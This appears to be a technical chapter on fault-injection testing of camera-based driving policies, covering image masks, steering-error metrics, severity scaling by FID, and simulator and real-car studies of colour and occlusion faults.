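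Faults with a graded effect have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Most of the camera settings for these levels are rules of thumb, and Possenti's group did not calibrate any of them against damaged sensors, so the levels are not comparable between faults. The group advises readers to treat results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

The toolkit models how faults change over time more carefully than most earlier masks do. It applies a fault in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. The user can list the bursts in a file or let the program draw them at random within limits on their number, length and total share of the recording. Lasting damage, such as a crack or a deposit on the window, keeps the same pattern throughout a burst, while passing faults get a new pattern in every frame. Some faults combine a fixed pattern with a changing one.

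All random choices come from one master seed, the number that starts the random number generator. For each frame, the toolkit records the fault, its severity, the burst and the seeds used, so another team can recreate any damaged frame from the clean one.

The toolkit has some limits that matter for a driving test. It applies at most one fault to each frame, so a tester can combine faults only where a routine already does so. Real dead pixels are usually isolated, but the toolkit draws them as small clusters that grow with the image size, because single dots would be invisible in print. It reads the file formats of one dataset, Boreas, so a tester has to connect it to the simulator before using it in a closed loop.

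### Choosing position, area and opacity

A mask over the sky may do nothing, while the same mask over a bend in the road may cause a swerve, so testing one position is not enough. A tester can move the mask across the image on a regular grid, draw positions at random, or search for the worst one. The grid gives a map of the effect. The random draw gives an average, which is only as realistic as the distribution of positions used. A worst-case search helps find weak spots, but its result should not be reported as the typical effect of dirt.

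**Area.** A count of pixels means little without the image size. The driving agent that Ceccarelli and Secci tested receives images of 384 × 160, or 61,440 pixels. Their 200 dead pixels therefore cover

200 / 61,440 ≈ 0.33%

of the image. On a 2.3-megapixel car camera, 200 dead pixels would cover only about 0.009%. They would also fade when software shrinks the image. If it averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, one black pixel in a uniform grey area of value 160 lowers the average only to 150. Black dots drawn on the small image are thus a much harsher fault than the same number of dead photosites in a large sensor.

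Cropping can change the masked area even more. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a Volkswagen Passat with a steering network inspired by DAVE-2. The network's input starts as an 800 × 503 pixel frame. Software cuts 204 rows from the top and 35 from the bottom, which leaves 264. A mask over the top 40% of the original frame would cover 201 rows, all of which the software discards, so unchanged steering would not be evidence of robustness.

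The table shows how other masks fare on the same frame.

| Mask | Share of camera frame | Share of network input |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Top half | 50% | 18% |
| Left half | 50% | 50% |
| Bottom 40% | 40% | 63% |
| Bottom half | 50% | 82% |

The last row matches a frame cut off halfway through transmission. Half of the camera frame is missing, but the network loses more than four fifths of its input.

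Many steering networks crop in a similar way. The network in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* receives an image whose top edge lies at the horizon and whose bottom edge spans 7.6 metres of ground. The preprocessing in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) removes the bonnet and everything beyond the horizon. It also narrows the view of a 120-degree camera to 90 degrees, which can remove a mask near the left or right edge. Testers should therefore report what share of the cropped image the mask covers, since the policy receives only that image. The masked share of the original frame is still useful for describing the physical fault.

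The effect of a mask can depend on how the missing pixels are arranged, as well as on their share of the image. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two ways of reducing the input of recent driving models to 56% of its pixels. Cropping moved the planned paths by 0.42 to 1.61 metres, while lowering the resolution moved them by 0.08 to 0.68 metres. For every model, the crop had at least twice the effect. Cropping removes whole regions, whereas lowering the resolution keeps a coarser view of the whole image. A single patch and a scatter of dots with the same total area can differ in the same way.

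**Opacity.** For a translucent mask, the tester can average the mask value m over the N pixels that remain after cropping to get the mean opacity:

A = (1/N) · Σ m(i, j)

A thin film with m = 0.2 everywhere and an opaque patch over a fifth of the image both have A = 20%. The film only weakens the contrast, so a lane line may remain visible, but the patch can hide the line completely. A report should therefore give both the covered area and the opacity.

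### Choosing fill, duration and attachment

The **fill value** matters for the same reasons as in a channel fault, and the tester should again insert it before normalisation to imitate a damaged camera. Mud is rarely pure black, and dirt that scatters low sunlight can be brighter than the road. A truncated frame may have black rows, or rows left over from the previous frame if the receiver did not clear its memory. Leftover rows can be more deceptive than black ones because the image still looks like a normal road.

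The tester should give the mask's duration in seconds as well as frames. In the car used for *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, the camera delivers 30 frames per second, but the driving software processes only about 12 and drops the rest. A mask on a single camera frame therefore has roughly a 40% chance of reaching the network. A mask that lasts one second would affect about 12 of the network's decisions.

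The moment when the blockage starts also matters. Rubaiyat and colleagues planned 200 runs in which blobs appeared only in risky situations, defined by the speed and distance of the car ahead, and another 200 in which blobs appeared at a random time and stayed until the end. The risky situation arose in only 140 of the first 200 runs, and hazards followed in 72 of those 140 (51%). In the second group, hazards followed in 74 of the 200 runs (37%). Choosing the moment therefore gave a higher hazard rate in the runs where blobs appeared, but it did not produce more hazards overall. These runs used a lane detector that the group had built themselves, because openpilot's own was not public.

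A mask for mud, cracks or dead pixels has to stay fixed in the frame. If a program draws new positions for every frame, the dirt flickers, and a policy that uses several frames may react to the flicker. A fixed mask also takes less computation, since the tester can generate it once. Lambertenghi and colleagues reused stored masks even for moving effects such as rain and smoke, so that the software could keep up with the car.

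A mask for a reliance test, which follows an object, needs the object's position in every frame.

A mask that represents something on the lens, such as mud, must be added to the image before any geometric correction. PilotNet's preprocessing, for example, warps each image so that it appears to come from a standard camera position. This would warp real mud along with the scene, but a mask added afterwards would keep its original shape and position.

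### A specification that others can repeat

The example below describes a brown smear on the frame from the Passat test. Row and column numbers start at 0 in the top left.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Frame and point of insertion | 800 × 503, RGB, before cropping and normalisation |
| Part that the policy receives | Rows 204 to 467, all columns |
| Shape and position | Ellipse centred on row 340, column 250; it extends 50 rows and 90 columns from the centre |
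| Opacity and edge | 0.8, then Gaussian blur with σ = 20 pixels |
| Fill value | (90, 75, 60) |
| Duration | Frames 100 to 399 at 30 frames per second, or 10 seconds |
| Attachment | Fixed to the lens |
| Mean opacity | 2.8% of the camera frame, 5.4% of the policy's input |
| Random seed and software version | No seed needed for this shape; version of the image library |

The specification for random blobs or cracks should include the seed, but that may not be enough, because a new version of a software library can generate a different pattern from the same seed. Ceccarelli and Secci resized their overlay pictures and adjusted the brightness where needed, so the original picture files do not fully determine the result either. It is safest to publish the finished mask as an image file, with one opacity value per pixel, along with the fill values and the list of affected frames.

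## Measuring steering errors on recorded images

An open-loop test of a camera fault needs recorded frames, the steering angle that a human driver chose at each frame, and at least two runs of the same policy. The procedure is short:

1. Choose frames from drives that the policy did not train on.
2. Run the policy on the clean frames and save each output.
3. Repeat the clean run. Any difference between the two clean runs is noise, which sets a lower limit on the effects the test can detect.
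4. Apply the fault to the same frames, run the policy again in the same order, and save the new outputs. Speed and route command stay as recorded. The order matters for any policy that carries information from one frame to the next.
5. Compare the new outputs with the clean outputs and with the human driver's steering.

### Two comparisons, two questions

For frame i, let h be the human's steering angle, y the policy's output on the clean image and y′ its output on the altered one. The change caused by the fault is d = y′ − y, and the policy's clean error is e = y − h. The error on the altered image is then

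y′ − h = e + d

Suppose the human driver steered 10° to the left, and the policy's output was 6° to the left on the clean image and 10° with the red channel blanked. Comparing the two outputs shows that the fault changed the steering by 4°. A tester who compared the policy only with the human would see the error fall from 4° to zero and conclude that the fault did no harm, or even helped.

A reliance test therefore needs the comparison with the clean output, because it measures whether the output depends on what the tester removed. This comparison also works on recordings without steering labels. A robustness test also needs the human driver's steering, to show whether the change made the policy's steering worse. The human's steering is not the only correct answer, since two careful drivers may pass the same parked car at different distances. PerturbationDrive, a test library that Lambertenghi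 and colleagues published in 2025, supports both comparisons.

Averaging the squares over all frames gives

mean (e + d)² = mean e² + mean d² + 2 · mean (e · d)

The last term is negative when the fault happens to counteract errors the policy was already making. A policy that steers badly on clean images can therefore appear robust.

### How an average hides a violent command

Most published results use one of four measures. In each, n is the number of frames, and q is the difference in one frame between the policy's steering output and either its output on the clean image or the human's steering.

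- Mean squared error (MSE) is (1/n) · Σ q².
- Mean absolute error is (1/n) · Σ |q|.
- Maximum deviation is the largest |q| in the recording.
- Mean accuracy counts the share of frames in which |q| is below a threshold, and averages that share over several thresholds.

In *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) set the thresholds for mean accuracy at 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75. These are presumably degrees of steering-wheel rotation. Turning the steering wheel by 75° turns the front wheels of a typical car by about 5°.

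The invented example below has 100 frames, or a little over three seconds of video at 30 frames per second. In the first case, the fault shifts every steering command by 6°. In the second, it shifts one command by 60° and leaves the other 99 unchanged.

| Measure | 6° in every frame | 60° in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 36 | 36 |
| Mean absolute error | 6° | 0.6° |
| Maximum deviation | 6° | 60° |
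| Mean accuracy | 66.7% | 99.2% |

MSE is the same in both cases, and two of the other measures make the violent command look nearly harmless. Mean accuracy is especially insensitive because one frame in 100 can lower it by at most one percentage point, and an error of 80° lowers it as much as one of 300°.

A low mean squared error (MSE) can also coincide with large steering errors in real recordings. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the Passat's steering network on a 128-second recording of 3,840 frames and compared its outputs with those for the clean frames. When they changed the white balance, the MSE stayed at or below 0.03 at every severity level, but the maximum deviation was 1.07. The unit is evidently radians at the steering wheel, so the largest deviation was about 61°. One such frame adds only 1.07²/3,840 ≈ 0.0003 to the MSE. Only one of the camera effects they tried kept the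 largest deviation below 60°.

Maximum deviation depends on a single frame, and a longer recording has more chances to include an outlier. Reporting the 99th percentile beside it helps, as does inspecting the frame that produced the maximum. None of the four measures accounts for the order of the frames. Ten bad commands in a row give the same result as ten scattered over a minute, although a car would respond to them very differently.

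To interpret mean accuracy, we also need the score of a dummy policy that always steers straight ahead. If the human's angle is 1° in 60% of frames and 20° in the rest, the dummy passes all six thresholds in the first group and two of six in the second, so its mean accuracy is 73.3% without using the camera. A real policy that scores lower than the dummy on altered images is less accurate, by this measure, than if it ignored the camera and drove straight.

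### Shen's channel-by-channel test

Shen's group published a set of scores for each colour channel in 2021. The network was the 2016 DAVE-2 design, so the result is historical, but the test is unusually detailed. The group trained the network on clean images only, then measured its mean accuracy on altered copies of the test set, using the human driver's steering as the reference.

They changed the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and value channels. Each had ten levels, five darker and five lighter, made with the blending formula and the five values of α given earlier, from 0.02 to 1. Blur, noise and lens distortion had five levels each. That makes 75 altered copies of the test set. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

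| Alteration | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red towards 0 | 87.8 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| Green towards 0 | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 48.2 | 44.2 |
| Blue towards 0 | 88.2 | 69.7 | 54.3 | 46.8 | 43.0 |
| Red towards 255 | 87.7 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| Green towards 255 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 43.7 | 40.0 |
| Blue towards 255 | 87.7 | 66.2 | 52.5 | 47.1 | 42.6 |
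| Saturation towards 0 | 88.1 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 58.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 88.2 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 76.4 | 73.2 |

The mildest change to any channel leaves the score at about 88%. At level 3, where α = 0.5, a channel still holds most of its information, but each of the three darkened channels already causes at least three quarters of the loss it causes at level 5. The network probably reacted more to unfamiliar values than to missing information.

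The results for different fill values support the same conclusion. A channel fixed at 0 and a channel fixed at 255 contain equally little information, but the score for red is 53.2% with one fill and 45.1% with the other. For blue, the two scores differ by only 0.4 points. Setting saturation to 0 removes every colour difference in the image, yet the score is higher than after fixing any single channel at 0 or 255. The resulting grey image has no tint and keeps the pattern of light and dark. These scores alone cannot show whether the drop to 43.0% means that the steering relies on blue.

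The scores above are from the SullyChen dataset. The detailed table does not name its dataset, but the largest gain from robust training in the detailed results for mixtures of several effects is 33.3 points. This matches the summary in the 2021 preprint, which gives 33.24 for SullyChen, 28.13 for Honda and 80.42 for Audi. Shen's group used recordings from all three and added Waymo in the later conference version, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*.

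SullyChen is one long drive on a road without junctions. Shen's group took five frames per second from it, about 10,000 in all, and split them at random into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 20:1:2. That leaves roughly 870 test frames, most of them recorded a fifth of a second before or after a training frame. The 88% therefore describes performance on the same road the network was trained on, and it would probably be lower elsewhere. With so few test frames, the sampling error of one score could be as large as 1.7 points, so the 1.2-point gap between blanking the green channel and blanking the blue one is weak evidence of a real difference.

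Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *AutoJoin* with networks they trained themselves, again on clean images only. They report averages over the 75 altered sets, 60 of which involve a change to one colour channel, counting hue, saturation and value as channels.

| Dataset | Network | Mean accuracy, clean → altered | Mean absolute error, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
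| SullyChen | DAVE-2 design | 86.2% → 66.2% | 3.4 → 11.3 |
| Audi | DAVE-2 design | 78.0% → 61.5% | 8.1 → 21.4 |
| Honda | ResNet-50 | 92.9% → 73.1% | 1.6 → 11.9 |
| Waymo | ResNet-50 | 61.8% → 56.0% | 19.5 → 31.8 |

Shen's 75 scores average 65.5%, so the SullyChen result held up well. Agreement was much poorer on the six mixtures of effects, where Shen's scores average 52.5% and Villarreal's 38.5%. The mixtures or the training must have differed.

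A small drop in accuracy does not prove robustness. On the Waymo dataset, mean accuracy fell by less than 6 points, but the network was already poor on clean images, and its mean absolute error still rose by more than 12. The dataset has no steering labels, so Shen's group measured error in the car's rate of turn, scaled to a range similar to that of steering angles.

### Comparing severities by Fréchet Inception Distance

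Level 3 blur is not necessarily as severe as level 3 red darkening. To compare different effects on a common scale of severity, Shen's group used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how different two sets of images are.

To calculate it, a tester passes both sets through InceptionV3, an image-recognition network trained on ordinary photographs, and records a list of numbers, or features, for each image. The features of each set have a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance is

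FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If a fault moves the feature's mean from 5 to 8 and its standard deviation from 2 to 1, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10.

Shen and colleagues tried ten settings of each effect, calculated the FID between the clean and altered images, and measured the network's accuracy. They kept five settings per effect, spaced more closely where accuracy changed quickly, so level 3 of one effect does not have the same FID as level 3 of another. To compare effects, they plotted the loss of accuracy against FID and defined sensitivity as the slope of the curve. By this measure, the network was more sensitive to changes in colour channels than to blur, noise or distortion. It was most sensitive to changes in the value channel of HSV and least sensitive to blur and noise.

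That ranking depends on the scale. Suppose blur lowers accuracy by 15 points and blanking the red channel lowers it by 35, with FIDs of 150 for blur and 100 for red. The average slopes are 0.10 and 0.35 points per unit, so the steering network looks more sensitive to losing red. If a different feature network gave distances of 30 for blur and 200 for red, the slopes would be 0.50 and 0.175, and the ranking would reverse even though the steering had not changed. InceptionV3 was trained to recognise objects in photographs. If its features respond strongly to blurred textures and weakly to a colour tint, a colour fault gets a low FID and therefore a steep slope.

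Shen's group sensibly used FID because equal steps in a setting such as lens distortion do not produce equal steps in image quality, and a single scale allows different effects to be compared. They also tried the plain distance between pixel values, but preferred FID partly because it spread the curves for different effects further apart. This makes the effects easier to distinguish, but it does not show that two faults with the same FID are equally severe. Their own curves give reason to doubt that they are, since darkening and lightening the same channel gave different accuracies at the same FID.

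Comparing the level 5 scores directly does not solve the problem, because channel values cannot go below 0 or above 255, whereas a tester can keep increasing blur until the image is uniform. Within the ranges tested, the network's score fell more with channel changes than with blur or noise. However, the strongest lens distortion reduced it to 49.2%, about as low as a blanked channel did, so colour changes were not the only ones to cause large drops. How a colour fault compares with a blurred lens in practice depends on how strong each one is in a real camera.

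### Newer tests of steering networks and planners

The 2026 Passat test is a useful comparison because its network follows the DAVE-2 design, but it uses the severity levels that Lambertenghi and colleagues set by eye. The table converts the results to degrees at the steering wheel. The middle column is the square root of the MSE at the worst severity level, and both columns show the change from the clean output.

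| Effect | Root mean squared change | Maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangles | 103° | 325° |
| False colour (channels swapped, inverted or averaged) | 101° | 387° |
| Black splatter | 74° | 227° |
| Greyscale | 35° | 129° |
| Gaussian blur | 35° | 122° |
| Saturation change | 29° | 115° |
| Gaussian noise | 29° | 131° |
| White balance | 10° | 61° |

Here greyscale and blur had almost the same effect, while in Shen's test removing the saturation reduced accuracy about twice as much as the strongest blur did. The two tests used different severity scales, kinds of grey and roads. The Passat drove on a street without lane markings, so removing colour could not obscure yellow or white paint. False colour had a far larger effect than greyscale, which suggests that wrong colour impaired this network more than missing colour did. Two kinds of partial occlusion, rectangles and splatter,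 also had large effects, but smaller patches would change the ranking.

Recent planners produce a path instead of a steering angle, so their open-loop tests use other measures. The usual one is L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned position and the position the human driver reached, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead. Many tests add a collision rate, the share of planned paths that would hit a recorded road user. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) gives both for a planner tested on nuScenes:

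| Images | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| All blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

Losing every camera except the front one added only 9 centimetres to the error but more than doubled the collision rate. Blank images raised the error by 2.17 metres, which provides a reference point that Shen's scores lack. Losing the other cameras therefore had about 4% of the effect on error that losing everything did. However, blank images are out-of-distribution, so part of the 2.17 metres may be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

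Under weather and lighting effects, too, a planner can have a low L2 error but do badly on collision measures. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports this for two planners, UniAD and VAD, in six conditions, including darkness, fog and rain. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested planners under noise, fog, snow and changes of brightness. None of these effects isolates a colour channel, so the results can't confirm or contradict Shen's ranking of red, green and blue.

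Labels such as "heavy" are not comparable between such tests either. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which examines a model that plans a path and explains it in words, classes Gaussian noise with σ = 50 as heavy. In Shen's test, the same σ was only level 2, and the steering network still scored 86.0%.

A planner's speed input can hide the effect of an image fault, especially on a straight road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that setting VAD's speed input to zero raised its L2 error by more than 800%, and that about 75% of nuScenes is simple straight driving. A tester should therefore report turns separately from straight driving and run the blank-image test on each.

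## Measuring what happens when the policy drives

A steady steering error of 6° over 100 recorded frames and a single error of 60° have the same mean squared error, but they would move a car by very different amounts. For small angles, a car whose front wheels stay at an angle δ from the correct one drifts sideways by about

y = s² · tan δ / (2L)

where s is the distance driven and L the distance between the axles. At 20 km/h, 100 frames at 30 frames per second cover 18.5 metres. If L is 2.8 metres and the front wheels turn by one fifteenth of the steering-wheel angle, the steady error moves the car 43 centimetres sideways. The single error moves it by 9 centimetres at most. Both figures assume that later commands do nothing about the drift, whereas in a closed-loop test the policy may correct it or make it worse.

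### Running the test

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early fault-injection tool for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The tool intercepts each camera image between the simulator and the driving network, alters it and passes it on. This takes very little code. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) prints the main loop of one CARLA agent, which collects the image and speed, then computes steering, throttle and brake, then applies them. The code that alters the image goes between the first and second steps.

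The full test runs as follows:

1. Choose a route, weather, traffic and a random seed, which fixes where the other road users start. Save all of them.
2. Drive the route with clean images.
3. Repeat the clean run with the same settings to measure the noise.
4. Drive again with the same settings, altering every frame that the fault should affect. Speed and route command reach the policy unaltered.
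5. In every run, log the policy's output, the command that the car received, the car's position and each collision or traffic violation.
6. End all runs by the same rules, for example on arrival, at a time limit or after a collision.
7. Compare each altered run with its own clean run.

Two runs with the same seed start alike but diverge once the fault changes how the car drives. If the fault makes the car brake half a second late at the first junction, the surrounding traffic reacts, and the two runs contain different scenes from then on. Comparing them frame by frame soon becomes meaningless, so the tester compares outcomes.

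Altering an image takes time, and a delay is itself a fault. When Jha's group delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds in their simulation, traffic violations per kilometre rose sharply. A simulator can avoid the problem by pausing until the policy outputs a command, but a real car keeps moving. For their 2026 road test, Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded every camera effect that took longer than 33 milliseconds per frame, which ruled out 5 of 42. Simple faults are well within the limit, with black rectangles taking 0.16 milliseconds on average, greyscale 0.56 and false colour 0.76.

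The command that reaches the car can also differ from the policy's output, so step 5 logs both. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark for end-to-end driving. Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a planner's steering with the angle towards a target point on the route. A planner given badly damaged images might then seem to steer well, even though the steering came from the controller.

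### Five measures and their traps

Jha and colleagues defined the first three of these measures:

- **Success rate** is the percentage of runs in which the car completes its route within a fixed time.
- **Violations per kilometre** is the number of traffic violations divided by the distance driven. Violations include leaving the lane, driving on the kerb and hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or object.
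- **Time to violation** is the time between the start of the fault and the violation that follows. A longer time gives the system more chance to detect the fault and recover.
- **Cross-track error** is the sideways distance between the path driven and a reference path.
- **Steering jitter** is the mean absolute change between consecutive steering commands, (1/(n − 1)) · Σ |uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁|, where uᵢ is the command in frame i and n the number of frames.

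A car that stands still commits few violations, so several of these measures can make a useless policy look safe. In an extreme example, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) in *AD²* added severe coloured stripes to every camera image of Transfuser, a CARLA agent that also uses a laser scanner. The agent completed 0.263% of a 1,130-metre route, or about three metres, with no recorded infractions.

CARLA's usual summary measure, the driving score, allows for this by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6, and each red light run by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25.2. Transfuser, which drove three metres, scored 0.263.

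Comfort measures can have the same weakness. Across eight driving models, *Comfortably Stuck* found a correlation of 0.97 between Bench2Drive's comfort score and the time a car spent stationary. The correlation fell to 0.06 with a corrected measure calculated over distance. A fault that makes a policy freeze would have raised the original score.

Time to violation is defined only for runs that contain a violation. Suppose one fault causes violations in 5 of 20 runs, after 8 seconds on average, and another causes them in all 20, after 15 seconds on average. The second fault has the longer average time to violation but is clearly worse. Plotting the share of runs still free of violations after each second is safer.

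Cross-track error depends on the reference path. On a street with parked cars, the lane centre may run through one of them, so Lambertenghi and colleagues built the reference for their road test from three clean drives. They left out the last five metres of any failed run so that the final swerve would not dominate the average.

Jitter depends on the frame rate. A smooth turn of the steering wheel at 30° per second counts as 1° per frame at 30 frames per second and 3° per frame at 10. The term "jitter" is also used for different quantities. In their 2025 simulator tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues calculated it from changes in the car's distance from the lane centre, relative to the lane width, so those percentages are not comparable with the steering jitter in their road test.

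### The first large simulator tests

Jha and colleagues used their tool to test a CARLA agent that had learned by imitation, adding two kinds of image noise, a solid occlusion, a transparent occlusion and a water drop. With these faults, the success rate and violations per kilometre varied more between test scenarios. A fault that is harmless on one route may therefore be serious on another, so an average over a handful of routes is unreliable.

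Ceccarelli and Secci then ran a much larger experiment. The journal version came out in 2023, but the drives date from 2020 and the agent from 2019, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They tested Chen and colleagues' camera-based agent, which had learned from a "privileged" agent, under 17 faults and a clean condition. Each condition had 150 runs, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. A third of the runs followed a straight road, a third included one turn, and a third were longer routes with several turns. Each run had 50 other vehicles, 30 pedestrians and the same random seed. A run ended when the car arrived, first collided, or took longer than it would have at an average speed of 10 km/h.

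The clean runs produced 4 collisions, all on the longer routes. Runs with a single dead pixel in the bottom right corner produced 5, and runs with banding, a pattern of faint dark stripes, produced 6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Completely black images were among the most harmful faults, along with strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Some runs with black images still succeeded on the straight road because the car drove ahead and nothing was in the way. A straight route is therefore a poor test of whether a policy needs its camera. With most of the other faults, collisions happened mainly in turns, and the agent could still usually avoid a vehicle directly in front.

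Ranking the faults by success rate gave a different order from ranking them by collisions. In some runs the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again, which counts as a failure but not as a collision.

The agent's training had included missing pixels, blur, noise and colour changes, so the good result with dead pixels may be due to training on similar images. However, such training did not ensure good driving, since blur and noise were still among the worst faults. Ceccarelli and Secci are inconsistent about 200 dead pixels. They first describe the agent as robust to this fault, then cite its collisions as evidence that small visual changes affect driving.

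The "no Bayer filter" fault, whose exact formula is uncertain, affected detection and driving very differently. In the test on recorded images, it ruined the results of most object detectors. The exception was DSGN, which lost only 3% of its average precision for two-dimensional boxes around cars and 19% for three-dimensional ones. DSGN uses two cameras, and the fault affected only one of them. In the drives, the fault was neither among the mildest nor among the five worst. Part of the difference may be that the driving agent had trained with altered colours and the detectors had not. In any case, a collapse in object detection is a poor predictor of how well a policy will drive if it plans its path without a separate detector.

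### Black rectangles, false colour and greyscale in two simulators

For their 2025 tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2-type networks to control steering and throttle, one for each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They tested each effect at five severity levels on each of ten roads, so each success rate below is based on 50 runs. The "cutout" effect places black rectangles on the image.

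| Effect | Udacity: success | Left road / out of time | Donkey Car: success | Left road / out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 0 / 0 | 100% | 0 / 0 |
| Black rectangles | 84% | 8 / 0 | 66% | 15 / 2 |
| False colour | 24% | 38 / 0 | 82% | 5 / 4 |
| Greyscale | 66% | 13 / 4 | 88% | 6 / 0 |
| Lower saturation | 52% | 15 / 9 | 88% | 6 / 0 |
| Higher saturation | 68% | 11 / 5 | 46% | 0 / 27 |

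False colour was by far the worst of these effects in Udacity, but in Donkey Car both black rectangles and higher saturation caused more failures than false colour did. Lambertenghi's group attribute the generally higher number of failures in Udacity to differences between the simulated cars. Udacity models wheel friction, whereas Donkey Car calculates the car's movement directly from the commands. The networks and scenery also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it shows that a ranking of colour faults from one simulator may not hold in another.

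Higher saturation in Donkey Car never made the car leave the road. All 27 failures were runs that took longer than 200 seconds, so the altered colours mainly affected the throttle. A test on recorded images that compared only steering angles would not have shown this.

An average over five levels does not show at which level failures begin. In Udacity, 12 of 50 runs with false colour succeeded. Those could be all ten runs at level 1 and two at level 2, which would mean that the network tolerates mild colour errors, or two or three runs at every level, which would mean that even mild errors usually make it fail.

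Lambertenghi's group set the severity levels by eye and discarded effects, such as large rotations, for which even a person could not give a sensible driving command. Every failure in the table therefore involves images that a person could still interpret. This makes the failures meaningful, although understanding a single picture at leisure is easier than steering by a stream of them.

### The same effects on a real car

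The 2026 road test is unusual because the network steered a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat, on a public street using the altered images. The street is 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked vehicles that partly block the right-hand lane. The camera tests used a shorter section with two turns. The network controlled only the steering, and the car drove at a constant 20 km/h, so it could not slow down when an image was poor.

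Lambertenghi and colleagues started each effect at level 5, the most severe. If the car completed the route, they moved on to the next effect. If it failed, they tried level 4, then level 3, and so on until a run succeeded. This saves a great deal of driving but assumes that a milder level is never more harmful than a severe one. That was not always true in their own tests on recorded images, where the error with smoke, for example, was greatest at level 4.

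They divided failures into five types. In an "erratic start", the steering command jumped by more than 0.3 between consecutive frames at the outset, which prevented the test from starting. The unit is probably radians, which would make the limit about 17° at the steering wheel. In an understeer failure, the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outwards, and in an oversteer failure it turns too sharply. The other two types are leaving the lane on a straight section and hitting a static obstacle, such as a parked car.

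The table compares driving with the results on recorded images. The second column is the root mean squared change in steering, in degrees at the steering wheel, at the worst level. The last two columns describe the run that the car completed.

| Effect | Change on recorded images | Highest level completed | Failures above that level | Cross-track error | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangles | 103° | 2 | Understeer at 3, erratic start at 4 and 5 | 0.75 m | 10.52 |
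| False colour | 101° | 2 | Collision at 3, 4 and 5 | 0.62 m | 5.93 |
| Raindrops | 79° | 5 | None | 1.11 m | 3.32 |
| Black splatter | 74° | 3 | Erratic start at 4 and 5 | 0.57 m | 11.60 |
| Histogram equalisation | 65° | 5 | None | 1.27 m | 13.13 |
| JPEG compression | 49° | 2 | Oversteer at 3, 4 and 5 | 0.78 m | 5.55 |
| Glass blur | 41° | 2 | Oversteer at 3, 4 and 5 | 1.29 m | 7.13 |
| Greyscale | 35° | 5 | None | 0.86 m | 4.80 |
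| High-pass filter | 18° | 4 | Collision at 5 | 0.83 m | 5.45 |

With false colour, the car set off normally but crashed after 13% to 57% of the route. Large black rectangles prevented it from starting, and smaller ones made it run wide in a turn. Greyscale caused none of these failures, even at full strength. This network could evidently drive that street without colour but not with false colour. The difference fits the recorded-image results, but it may not hold on roads with yellow and white lines.

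False colour covers several operations, so the three collisions cannot show which operation was responsible. They also do not show what would have happened if a single channel had gone black.

Cross-track error and jitter measure different driving faults. With raindrops, the car steered smoothly but drove more than a metre from the reference path, while with black splatter it stayed closer to the path but steered jerkily. Neither measure gives a fair comparison of false colour with greyscale, because the values for one come from level 2 and those for the other from level 5.

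The table also lacks clean values for the same section of street. In separate drives, made to test a retrained version of the network, the original network had a clean cross-track error of 1.18 metres over the full 450 metres. That is more than the 0.86 metres under greyscale, but removing colour probably did not improve the driving. The separate drives took place on a different day and over a longer route, and because of such differences each altered run needs its own clean run.

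### When recorded images predict the wrong faults

Glass blur and greyscale changed the steering by similar amounts on recorded images, 41° and 35°. On the road, the car failed at three levels of glass blur but at no level of greyscale. The high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes broad areas of light and dark, changed the steering on recorded images by only 18°, but the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route. Raindrops and histogram equalisation, a contrast adjustment, changed it far more, and the car still reached its destination.

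Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the overall agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between mean squared error on recorded images and failure rate on the road was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.64. For maximum steering deviation, it was 0.55. Tests on recorded images therefore give some warning of trouble, but they do not rank the faults reliably.

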